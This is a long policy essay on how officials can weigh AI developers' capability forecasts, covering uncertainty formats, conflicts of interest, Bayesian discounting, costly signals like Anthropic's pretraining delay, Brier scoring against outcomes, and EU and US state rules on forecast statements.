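A developer's 60% forecast could stand for [0.6, 0.4, 0], meaning she has all the evidence she needs and it points to a 60% chance. It could also stand for [0.06, 0.04, 0.9], meaning she has only a tenth of the evidence she needs, and that evidence points to 60% too. Plausibility is 60% in the first case and 96% in the second. New evidence is much more likely to change the second forecast.

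The method becomes harder to use when analysts combine experts' forecasts. Suppose two experts with separate evidence give forecasts of 15% and 20%, and the rest of each forecast represents ignorance, not evidence against the event. The chance that neither expert's evidence is informative is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, so the combined Belief is 32%, higher than either forecast, and the Plausibility is 100%.

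Now suppose the rest of each forecast is evidence against the event. The weight on the experts agreeing that it will happen is 0.15 × 0.20, or 3%, and the weight on them agreeing that it won't is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%. The remaining 29% is where they contradict each other. Yager's rule treats this contradiction as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 3 ÷ 71, or about 4%.

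So the same two statements can produce a Belief of 32%, 4% or 3%, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst prefers. Lohn acknowledges this as an important shortcoming. If both experts have read the same articles, he recommends a third method that works much like an average. He also says people may be less accurate with these measures, because forecasters have had more practice with probabilities. His aim is clearer communication, but he doesn't report testing the terms on officials. Given how people interpret "likely", many would probably take "96% plausible" to mean the event is almost certain.

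### Which format could an official use?

Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is, and Sarma and colleagues recommend using scenarios to plan for AGI in the same way. Planners would choose a few scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for. They would then separate measures that are useful in all of them, such as government expertise in testing AI systems, from measures that make sense only if AI advances quickly, such as strict near-term safety rules. They would also name signs that should make them reconsider, such as AI systems finishing software projects of several weeks on their own or automating more than half of AI research.

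A treasury can't decide how to divide its money from scenarios alone. Bengio and colleagues offer governments three paths to 2030, and a minister who wants to do nothing can plan for the one in which progress slows. Even the Taiwan planners have to decide how much to spend on that crisis rather than others, which requires at least a rough idea of the odds.

| Format | What an official might read | Main weakness |
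|---|---|---|
| Single probability | "60% by the end of 2028" | Hides how much evidence there is |
| Range | "40% to 70% by the end of 2028" | Readers barely notice how wide it is |
| Lohn's three numbers | "Evidence for 6%, against 4%, unknown 90%" | Unfamiliar, and combining experts is contentious |
| Scenarios | "Progress could slow, continue or accelerate" | No guide to how much to spend on each |

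The easiest part of Lohn's proposal to adopt needs no arithmetic. Officials would keep asking for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A senator could ask both questions at a hearing. Clark's essay contains the material for an answer. Its evidence is strong on engineering but thin on whether AI can come up with new research ideas, which "60%" alone doesn't convey.

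With a range and those two answers, the labour ministry could make some decisions without settling the argument. Its $1 billion retraining centres are worth building if the chance of transformative AI by 2040 is above 5%. The panel's estimate of one in three is far above that, and so is half that estimate. If the centres cost $8 billion, the threshold would be 40%, and no forecaster has a good enough record to establish whether the true chance is above or below it. The ministry might then build a few centres and reassess in two years.

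## How much should a forecast count when the forecaster has a stake in it?

When heads of AI companies forecast larger and earlier changes than outside experts do, they may have seen evidence the outsiders haven't, or they may be promoting a business that depends on those changes. Often both are true, so an official has to decide how much weight to give a forecast from someone who gains if she believes it.

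### What a developer gains or loses from a bold forecast

Investors pay more for a company if they expect its best product in two years rather than twenty. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, the largest offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In June, about a week after the company confidentially filed for the sale, Clark and a colleague had warned that AI might soon build its own successors. The timing made some observers suspect hype (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the company's prospectus and concluded that its core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals otherwise (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If he is right, Clark's 60% for automated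 AI research is also roughly an estimate of whether Anthropic's plan will work.

Governments can also buy from AI developers and grant them favours. A defence ministry that expects powerful AI in two years has more reason to sign a contract now, and an energy ministry with the same expectation has more reason to approve the 50 gigawatts that Anthropic requested.

Forecasts of danger can also help to justify rules that suit large companies. If every frontier model needed $20 million of outside testing, Anthropic, with revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, could easily afford it, but a start-up might give up. David Sacks accused the company of running a "regulatory capture agenda" of this kind, which it denies. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) described the leading companies' plans to coordinate as "cartelization"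 and suggested that their high spending could be the real reason they want to slow down. That explanation fits Anthropic poorly, because by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company had $131 billion on hand and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026.

Developers also benefit from a reputation for safety. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that many of the company's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that customers and the media sometimes respond similarly. Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, had joined for the company's safety reputation, according to the commentary site The State of AI. Officials therefore shouldn't assume that an executive who sounds frightened is speaking against their company's interests.

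Developers also have reasons to understate their forecasts. A company that predicts automated AI research by 2028 gives lawmakers a reason to ban that research. If something goes wrong, the company may also find it harder to defend itself in court because it had acknowledged the danger in writing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Bold forecasts also annoy the public and politicians, as Senator Moreno's letter showed.

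Which of these pressures is stronger depends on the audience. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety when it wrote to investors. Yet Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages list risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Both can be true because a company may be sued for leaving a risk out of a prospectus but doesn't have to say how likely each listed risk is. The prospectus's mention of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic expects.

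Former employees have stakes too. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which promotes its own plan for delaying superintelligence, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Lawfare notes. Early forecasts of superintelligence make that plan look more urgent. Selection might explain Coxon's warning, though money doesn't. Among thousands of employees at several companies, a few will probably be alarmed enough to resign whether or not the danger is real, and reporters will hear from them rather than from unworried colleagues who stayed.

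### What insiders know

Insiders have used models that the public hasn't, and they know which training methods have recently failed, how much computing power their company will have next year and how much of its research AI already does. An outsider who relies on published benchmarks may be months behind. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its models "increasingly perform our research", including its safety research. That statement deserves more weight than a forecast, because it describes present facts and securities law punishes companies for misleading investors about those.

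In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development. The signatures are good evidence that this belief is widespread inside the companies, but much weaker evidence that it is correct, because the signatories read the same papers, talk to one another and chose to work in a field they expected to matter.

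An insider's advantage is also narrow. Someone at Anthropic may know a great deal about the next Claude model but no more than an informed outsider about OpenAI's next model, how quickly hospitals will adopt AI, or whether Congress will pass a law. The advantage probably shrinks for forecasts further into the future, since a researcher can learn more from this month's experiments about next year than about 2035.

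### How far should an official move?

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a forecast from an interested source should change an official's estimate. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that automated AI research will arrive by the end of 2028. Among 100 possible worlds that look the same to her, it arrives in 20. If it is coming, an AI company will issue a bold forecast with probability 0.8, which happens in 16 of those 20 worlds. If it isn't coming, the company will still issue one with probability 0.6 because it wants investment, which happens in 48 of the other 80. The company therefore issues the forecast in 64 worlds, and automated AI research arrives in 16 of them, so an official who hears the forecast should raise her estimate from 20% to 25%.

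A source with less at stake might make a bold forecast with probability 0.8 if the event is coming but only 0.2 if it isn't. If an official initially gives the event a 20% chance, then out of 100 possible worlds, the source would make the forecast in 16 of the 20 where the event is coming and in 16 of the 80 where it isn't. After hearing the forecast, the official should therefore move to 50%.

| Source | Chance of a bold forecast if the event is coming | Chance of one if it isn't | Official's probability after a bold forecast | After no bold forecast |
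|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that gains from hype | 0.8 | 0.6 | 25% | 11% |
| Source with little at stake | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% | 6% |
| Company with reasons to keep quiet | 0.4 | 0.05 | 67% | 14% |

The third row shows why the direction of the interest matters. A company that fears regulation may say nothing even when it expects the event, so the official can infer little from its silence. But if the company does make a bold forecast, she should shift her own estimate further than she would if the neutral source had made it.

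How far a government should shift its estimate after hearing a forecast depends on how much more likely the company would be to make that forecast if the event were coming than if it weren't. If the company would say the same thing whatever it knew, its forecast provides no evidence. The evidence can be weak even if everyone at the company is honest. People who already expect powerful AI soon are more likely to join an AI developer, and those who don't may leave or never apply. Sincere staff could therefore make bold forecasts in most cases where the event isn't coming.

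Officials can also go wrong by counting the same evidence several times. Suppose three executives of the first company each make the forecast. If the official treated the forecasts as independent, she would multiply her odds by 0.8/0.6 three times and get 37%. If the executives all rely on the same internal results and have the same incentives, she should stay close to 25%.

Nobody can measure the 0.8 and the 0.6 for a real company. An official could roughly estimate the second number by counting how often the company's earlier predictions were bold about things that didn't happen. Even without an estimate, she can ask whether the company would have made the same forecast anyway.

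### Why an interested adviser has to be vague

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), two economists worked out how much an adviser can convey when the listener knows that their interests differ. Their adviser knows something the listener doesn't, can say anything at no cost, and cares about what the listener does next. They showed that, in any stable outcome, the adviser in effect reports only which range the truth falls in. (A 2021 correction repaired part of the proof and left the result standing.)

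Suppose the right level of preparation for a government is a number from 0 to 100, every number is equally likely beforehand, and only the developer knows the right one. The official wants to match that number, but the developer wants her to go 10 points higher. If she believed the developer's number, a developer who knew the answer was 50 would say 60. Once she learned to subtract 10, the developer would say 70, and exact numbers would soon be uninformative.

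"Low" and "high" could still be informative. Suppose the official takes "low" to mean 0 to 30 and prepares at 15, the middle of that range, and takes "high" to mean 30 to 100 and prepares at 65. The developer wants her to prepare at 10 points above the true answer. If the answer is 10, the developer wants 20, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it honestly says "low". If the answer is 30, the developer wants 40, which is 25 points from either response, so the two categories divide there. With a gap of 10 points, any scheme with three categories would give the developer a reason to misreport some answers.

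If the gap were only 2 points, there could be five categories, covering 0–4, 4–16, 16–36, 36–64 and 64–100. They get wider towards the top because the developer is tempted to overstate, so low forecasts are more believable and can be more exact. At a gap of 25 points or more, nothing the developer says is informative. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, advisers who want exactly what the listener wants can reveal everything, while those with directly opposed interests can reveal nothing.

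By this reasoning, an official should treat a developer's 60% as "high" and not worry about whether it was really 55% or 65%. But the result assumes that advisers can lie without consequences for themselves. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places this assumption at one end of a continuum and, at the other, the assumption that advisers can hide facts but can't lie about them. A forecast for 2028 is close to the first end, while a benchmark score that outsiders can reproduce is close to the second. Developers who want officials to believe an exact number should therefore support it with as much checkable evidence as they can.

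### What happened with stock analysts

Investment banks employ analysts who publish forecasts and recommendations about companies. The banks also earn fees from some of those companies for selling their shares to the public, so the analysts have a stake in sounding optimistic.

Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied companies that had recently gone public. In the first month that analysts were allowed to comment, those at the bank that led the share sale issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts elsewhere. The shares they recommended then did worse than shares recommended by unconnected analysts, and investors did not fully account for the bias.

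The bias was stronger in forecasts that took longer to check. Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, found that analysts whose banks had underwriting relationships with a company were more optimistic about its long-term growth but generally not about its earnings, which companies report within months. If AI developers behave the same way, an official should discount a company's forecast for 2030 more heavily than its forecast for next spring.

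A pessimistic forecast can be useful when it comes from a source with a stake in optimism. In *Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms*, Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007) found that independent firms' "buy" recommendations outperformed those of investment banks by almost 8 percentage points a year. The banks' "hold" and "sell" recommendations outperformed those of independent firms by about 4.5 points. An analyst whose employer wants good news probably needs strong evidence to publish bad news, as in the third row of the table above.

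Experienced listeners can learn to adjust for a forecaster's stake. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, found that large traders bought after a "strong buy", did nothing after a "buy" and sold after a "hold". They discounted recommendations even more when the analyst's bank had worked for the company. Small traders took the recommendations literally. Large traders have heard thousands of recommendations and seen the results, while a legislator who hears a handful of AI forecasts in a career is more like a small trader.

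### Does declaring the interest help?

An official ought to be on her guard when a developer opens its briefing by admitting that it will earn more if she believes it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) used an experiment with jars of coins to test whether such admissions work.

Some participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, and earned more the closer they got. Others acted as advisers, who could examine the jar closely and then sent the guesser a suggested value. In one of the three groups, advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the guess was high, and the guesser knew this in only one of them.

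| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | about $16.50 | about $14.20 |
| High guess, not disclosed | about $20.20 | about $16.80 |
| High guess, disclosed | about $24.20 | about $18.10 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by about another $4. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by only about $2.70 more than those who didn't, so their guesses were less accurate and they earned less money. Cain and colleagues thought that disclosure made advisers feel morally free to exaggerate, since they had given fair warning, and encouraged them to inflate their advice to offset the expected discount. Their follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), found that each mechanism can make advice more biased.

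Disclosing a stake may also put pressure on the listener. Sunita Sah and colleagues found in 2013 that people who trusted an adviser less after a disclosure could still feel more pressure to follow the advice. Refusing the advice can look like accusing the adviser of corruption. An official meeting a chief executive could feel similar pressure.

Later experiments had mixed results. In some, disclosure did less harm or even helped when advisers faced penalties, or when listeners got feedback on whether the advice had been good. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure could still make things worse and might be unnecessary if advisers competed for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works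 best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. Bias is usually subtler in medicine, their main concern, and in AI companies, where a researcher may be biased and completely sincere.

Officials already know that Anthropic and OpenAI profit from AI, so disclosing this would add little. Disclosure is more useful for conflicts that officials can't see, such as when the researcher who made the forecast owns shares worth millions, or when the think tank endorsing it takes money from the company.

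### A second estimate, and a forecast without a request

The last experiment in the 2011 follow-up tested a better remedy. People discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw it next to unbiased advice. A government can apply this by getting an independent estimate of the same event and putting it next to the company's. If the company says 60% and the independent forecaster says 30%, officials can ask what evidence explains the difference.

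It is hard to find someone who has seen the unreleased models but doesn't profit from them. Don Moore, one of the coin-jar researchers, says in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that the conflicts themselves are the real problem and that people should try to eliminate them. Governments can't do that while the only people who have worked with a new model are employees of the company that built it. The outside evaluators Amodei promised to admit in September have since started work. Anthropic invited them to check safety practices, but they could also say whether AI is doing as much of the research as the company claims. They would be more independent if the government chose and paid them, since a company can withdraw an invitation.

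Anthropic also has a trust of "financially disinterested trustees" that generally has the power to choose a majority of the company's directors, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In principle, the trustees could review forecasts before they reach a government. Mowshowitz doubts they would be much of a check, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He sees it as a good governance body but not a safety one.

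Developers could also separate their forecasts from their policy requests. Officials who read Anthropic's March 2025 submission couldn't tell whether its request for electricity had influenced its forecast of when powerful AI would arrive. A developer's research staff could write down their probability before the policy team decides what to ask for. The developer could also tell officials what it thinks the probability would be if they refused the request.

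Separating stock analysts from bankers appears to have reduced some of the analysts' bias. In a 2003 settlement with US regulators, ten large banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and to keep their analysts apart from the bankers who sell shares. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that analysts whose banks had business with a company were afterwards no more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations, though they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. The regulators had changed how banks could pay and supervise their analysts, which goes much further than putting a forecast and a request in separate documents.

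### Actions that cost something

Companies can also back their words with expensive actions. In the Crawford and Sobel example, talk conveys little because it costs nothing. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier work showing that an adviser who can visibly throw money away may be able to convey more. This works only if the action is more attractive to a company that believes what it says than to one that is bluffing.

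Spending on computing power seems to pass this test for bold forecasts. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spending about $800 billion on it, six times the company's cash on hand. A company that expected AI to stall would be unlikely to sign such contracts. But if AI did stall, much of the loss would fall on investors and suppliers, and a company could sign expecting only growing demand, not automated AI research. The contracts also give Anthropic a new interest, because it now needs investors and customers to keep believing in rapid progress.

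A company that warns of danger can show that it is sincere by slowing its own work. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files needed to copy it, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. More than 100 technical employees would move from capabilities work to alignment and related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company would also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Amodei presented these steps as a "demonstration of our belief" in the rules he wants governments to adopt.

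The delay probably cost Anthropic substantial revenue. If the next model would raise revenue by a fifth, a six-week delay would cost about $1.5 billion in sales at the third quarter's rate. A rival could also get ahead, since Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, citing Reuters. The essay contained other news, so the delay may not explain the rise. But if investors reward a company for slowing down, a company that didn't believe its own warnings might do it too.

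Critics mostly argued that the steps were too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought this estimate slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the company can still make much of the same progress. He expected the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it while AI research was becoming automated, it would delay full automation by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their estimate does not independently confirm Lifland's, because they used a model from the AI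 Futures Project, for which he writes. That project also has a stake, since its policy plan calls for a much longer slowdown. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he judged that Amodei was now offering to slow to 85.

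These criticisms concern how much safer the delay makes the world, but an official assessing Anthropic's credibility is asking how much the company gave up. A company can give up a lot by delaying and still barely slow the field, because its competitors carry on. Anthropic's own record makes the delay more surprising. In February it had dropped a promise not to train models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance, and its chief science officer said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". Mowshowitz read the October prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down on its own, but a month later it did slow down a little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he concluded that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a near-term sacrifice and sometimes doesn't.

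Even a very expensive delay would show only that Anthropic's leaders are sincere about the danger, not that they are right. It would be only indirect evidence for Clark's 60%, since someone could delay a model because its weights are badly protected while thinking that automated AI research is ten years off.

Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic had a training run to delay. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose such a blatant trick. That is plausible, but a government should not rely on it. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, had told Fortune (2026) that the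 industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check the training schedule as it stood in October and tell officials whether a run was due to start in November.

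## How can developers be held to account for their forecasts?

To judge how well a developer forecasts, officials have to record its forecasts and score them against what happened once the dates have passed. Delaying a model can show that the developer believes its own warnings, but not that it forecasts well.

### What one outcome can prove

The usual measure is the Brier score, which researchers have used to grade officials and tournament forecasters. It is the squared error (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Someone who knows nothing can score 0.25 on every question by answering 50%. Clark's 60% forecast for automated AI research by the end of 2028 will therefore score somewhat better or somewhat worse than a 50% guess, and a miss wouldn't prove that 60%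 was the wrong probability.

Over many forecasts, forecasters can expect the best Brier score, which is the lowest, by giving their real opinion. A developer that believes an event has a 60% chance and says so can expect an average score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24. If it says 90% to impress a minister, it can expect 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.33. Understating the chance as 30% also gives 0.33. But a developer that makes only one large forecast risks little by exaggerating, and if the event happens, its 90% will score better than 60% would have.

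Suppose an official wants to know whether a company's forecasters are right 60% or 80% of the time, counting them as right when the outcome they called more probable happens. She could collect 33 forecasts and set a pass mark of 25 correct. Forecasters who are right 60% of the time would pass by luck about 4% of the time, while those who are right 80% of the time would pass four times out of five. This is a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. Telling 60% from 70% to the same standard would take about 142 forecasts.

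A company that made one forecast a year, each looking three years ahead, would not have its 33 results until about 2061, whereas ten forecasts a quarter, each due within three months, would produce them in a year. This assumes that the forecasts are independent. Ten forecasts about how one new model will score on ten similar tests will mostly come true or fail together, so they count for little more than one. A good record on next quarter's benchmarks would be only partial evidence that the company's forecasts for 2028 are reliable, but officials currently have almost no record to judge by.

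Small forecasts help only if they measure something that matters. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by some point between that June and September, and perhaps essentially all of it by about March 2026. In late 2025 *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, concluded that the 90% prediction had not come true, though the situation was somewhat complicated. By September 2026 Kokotajlo was telling senators that AI wrote almost all the code at companies like Anthropic, so the prediction about March was probably not far off. But lines of code were a poor guide to progress. Anthropic's employees had said that Claude sped them up by only 20–40% when it was probably already writing most of the company's code.

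Anthropic's projection that training one frontier model would take five gigawatts by 2027 was a better small forecast, because power is easy to measure and energy officials care about it. But "by 2027" could mean by the start or the end of 2027, and a company would have to let outsiders see its electricity use for them to check the forecast.

### Has powerful AI arrived on time?

Anthropic's largest forecast is now due. Anthropic worded it several ways, most of which gave a date of late 2026 or early 2027, and the submission listed four properties that powerful AI would have. By early December 2026, outsiders could judge parts of that list.

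| Property | Evidence by early December 2026 | Can anyone judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis | In mathematics, yes. Anthropic set no test for "most disciplines" |
| Can use every interface open to a person doing digital work | AI agents browse the web and operate computers | Only with a list of tasks and a pass mark, and Anthropic gave neither |
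| Works alone on complex tasks for hours, days or weeks | At least 16 hours on METR's test | Hours, yes. Weeks are beyond what the test can measure |
| Controls laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools | Ordinary software already sends commands to such machines | No, because Anthropic set no standard of skill |

The evidence is strongest in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reported that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines of computer-checked code to 76,000. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859, so it would be unreasonable to say the system falls short of the best humans in this field. Alpöge guided the work, but the property concerns intellect, and Anthropic listed the ability to work alone as a separate property.

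Anthropic's comparison with Nobel winners is less helpful in three of the four disciplines it named, because mathematics, computer science and engineering have no Nobel Prize. Biologists can win the prizes for medicine or chemistry, but a Nobel usually honours one discovery, often decades after the scientist made it. No exam tests for Nobel-level ability, and Anthropic did not say how evaluators should measure it.

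The property about working alone has two possible meanings. "Over extended periods" could mean the time a skilled person would need for the same work, which is what METR's tests measure. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that the model Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, or two working days, which was close to the longest time its tasks could measure. The phrase could also mean how long the machine runs. On that reading, OpenAI's agents worked for about 88 hours in September to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem. Anthropic also gave no success rate. METR's 16 hours is for success half the time, and its best figure at 80% in the spring was 3.1 hours. Anthropic compared powerful AI to "a highly capable employee", which suggests a success rate well above half.

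Without a pass mark, a forecaster can't be sure that the event hasn't already happened. In October 2024, five months before its submission, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could move a mouse and type. It was clumsy, but the definition doesn't rule out clumsiness. *Machines of Loving Grace*, the Amodei essay that the submission cites, also specifies that the company could run millions of copies of the system at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. That is much easier to count, but the submission left it out.

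#### A stricter test

Redwood Research tried to turn the definition into something that could fail. On its reading, powerful AI would be able to do three things:

- carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people would;
- do the remote scientific work of almost any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

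If AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast is false. In late 2025, Redwood gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. Redwood's test is stricter than Anthropic's wording but still relies on insiders, because AI companies' employees are best placed to see whether AI has taken over their research.

Redwood also worked backwards from March 2027 to set out what should happen before then. By March 2026, AI should usually succeed at engineering tasks that take a person a day, and make research engineers 1.8 times as fast. By September 2026, it should usually succeed at tasks that take a person many months, and make research engineers five times as fast. It should be able to do virtually all research engineering by December 2026 and virtually all AI research by February 2027.

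The early milestones roughly came true. Redwood had argued against Anthropic's forecast partly by extending METR's trend, which pointed to 16-hour tasks at 50% reliability and three-hour tasks at 80% by the end of 2026. METR reported both results about half a year earlier than that. Redwood assumed that real engineering tasks inside a company are about twice as hard as METR's, so 16 hours on METR's tasks corresponds to eight hours of company work, or one working day, which is the March milestone.

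Other evidence favours Redwood. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from earlier in 2026, estimated that AI made engineers at the leading companies only about 1.6 times as fast. It estimated that AI progress as a whole was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is just one of the things that progress depends on. Those estimates may be out of date, since Amodei has said that progress sped up drastically over the summer. The nearest public figure for the September milestone is the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude led in August, which was 26%. Reaching nearly 100% by February 2027 would take a jump about three times as large as the one in the previous six months. An official should probably put the chance of this above Redwood's 6% but below 50%.

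If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, nobody will be able to give Anthropic's forecast a Brier score, because the company never stated a probability. Redwood noted that some of Anthropic's statements sounded like more than 50% and others like a substantial chance, perhaps over 25%. After a miss, an 80% forecast, the usual reading of "we expect", would score 0.64, where lower is better. A 50% forecast would score 0.25 and a 25% forecast 0.06. Without a stated probability, a company can later claim it meant whichever one scores best.

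Redwood assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. On that assumption, if powerful AI does not arrive by the forecast date, an official should raise her trust in Redwood's forecasting relative to Anthropic's by a factor of about 1.9, because Redwood gave that outcome a 94% chance and Anthropic gave it 50%. If powerful AI does arrive by then, she should raise her trust in Anthropic's forecasting relative to Redwood's by a factor of about eight, because Anthropic gave that outcome a 50% chance and Redwood gave it 6%.

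### Which laws apply to a forecast?

A poor forecasting score damages only a developer's reputation. Several laws add penalties, but nearly all of them depend on whether the speaker was honest or careful.

| Rule | Does it reach an honest but badly wrong forecast? | Might it deter candour? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Not merely because the forecast was wrong | Only a little, since estimates are confidential |
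| SB 53 (California) and the RAISE Act (New York) | Only if the forecast was unreasonable and about catastrophic risk | Yes, by making silence safer |
| US false-statement and perjury offences | No | Mostly by encouraging vague words |
| US consumer protection law | Possibly, if the forecast helped to sell a product and lacked a reasonable basis | Too early to tell |
| US securities law | Only if the company misled investors about the basis for it | Probably more than the others |

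#### Europe's timeline estimates

The European Union has come closest to making developers forecast. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can show that it is meeting those duties. The European Commission calls the code voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta declined.

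Signatories divide each risk into tiers and estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. For example, a company whose best model is in the second of four tiers for biological weapons would estimate when it will have a model in the third. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or forecasts made with other companies. The company has to give a justification that includes "underlying assumptions and uncertainties".

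The AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, receives an unredacted copy of the document within five business days of the company confirming it. Companies reassess the whole document at least every twelve months after releasing a model, and must record what changed and why whenever they update it. An official in Brussels could therefore compare estimates from two years and read the company's reasons for changing a forecast date. American officials have no comparable record for powerful AI.

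The estimates could eventually produce a track record, but slowly. The code names four risks that every signatory must consider, including cyberattacks and loss of control. A company that made one estimate a year for each would have 33 results after about eight years, and those results would be far from independent. A range of dates can be given a Brier score only if the company also states the probability that the true date falls inside it, which the code allows but does not require. Companies also define their own tiers, so two companies' estimates for "tier three" may refer to different events.

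A company should not be penalized for an honest estimate that turns out badly wrong. The code treats information about future developments as "subject to change". The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches of the AI Act, including giving misleading information in reply to a formal request. A careless estimate might conceivably count as a breach, but a reasoned one that proved wrong almost certainly wouldn't. Confidentiality also makes it easier for companies to be frank, since neither investors nor rivals see the estimate, but it prevents outside researchers from checking it.

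#### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) forbids frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

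Most capability forecasts fall outside that definition. Clark's 60% forecast is about AI building its own successors, which is not on the list. Amodei's September warning that a swarm of agents might take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage fits much better, at least as far as it concerned Anthropic's own models. Hubinger's ">10%" estimate was also about catastrophe, but he gave it as his personal view, and the ban applies to developers.

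The ban exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer tells the state that its next model has less than a 1% chance of giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and the model does so six months later. If the company's tests had shown no warning signs, the exception protects it. If its own testers had put the chance at 30% and executives ignored them out of carelessness, the statement was honest but perhaps not reasonable. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers added this exception by amendment and also cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

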